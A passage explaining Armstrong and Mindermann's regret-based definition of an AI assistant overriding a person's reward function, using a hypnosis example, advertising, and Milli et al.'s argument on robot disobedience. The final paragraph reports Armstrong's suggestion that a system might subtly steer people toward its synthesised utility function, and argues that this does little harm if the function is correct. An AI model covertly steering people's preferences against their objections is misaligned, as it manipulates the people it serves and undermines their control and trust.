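Under the third explanation, salad is worth 1 to Omar and cake −1, so he scores −20 with hypnosis and 20 without it, a regret of 40. Under the first two, cake is worth 1 to him once he is hypnotised, so he scores 20 either way and the regret is 0. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an assistant overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. By this definition, the assistant has overridden Omar's reward function only if the third explanation is true, and his behaviour can't show that it is.

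They apply the same test to advertising. An informative advertisement helps people get what they want, and a manipulative one leads them away from it, but both can increase sales. A system that counts purchases as evidence of preferences will infer that people want whatever it has manipulated them into buying.

Awkwardly, the definition doesn't treat leaving a person alone as neutral. If the assistant could use hypnosis to stop Omar eating cake at the café, and he really wants salad, then doing nothing also leads to avoidable regret and counts as overriding him. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot that serves an irrational person well shouldn't always obey. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the "darker side" of that argument, since such a robot would take control away from the person. Making non-interference the default would be one way to prevent this.

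Armstrong's own programme faces a version of this problem. He expects people to resist if a machine tells them what their true preferences are, and has suggested that the system might subtly steer them towards accepting the synthesised utility function if that function is safe. A reader replied that anyone who discovered this would trust the system less and rebel more. Whether steering Omar towards the function counts as overriding him depends on whether the function or his objection is the better guide to what he wants. If the function is correct, steering him towards it does him little or no harm.
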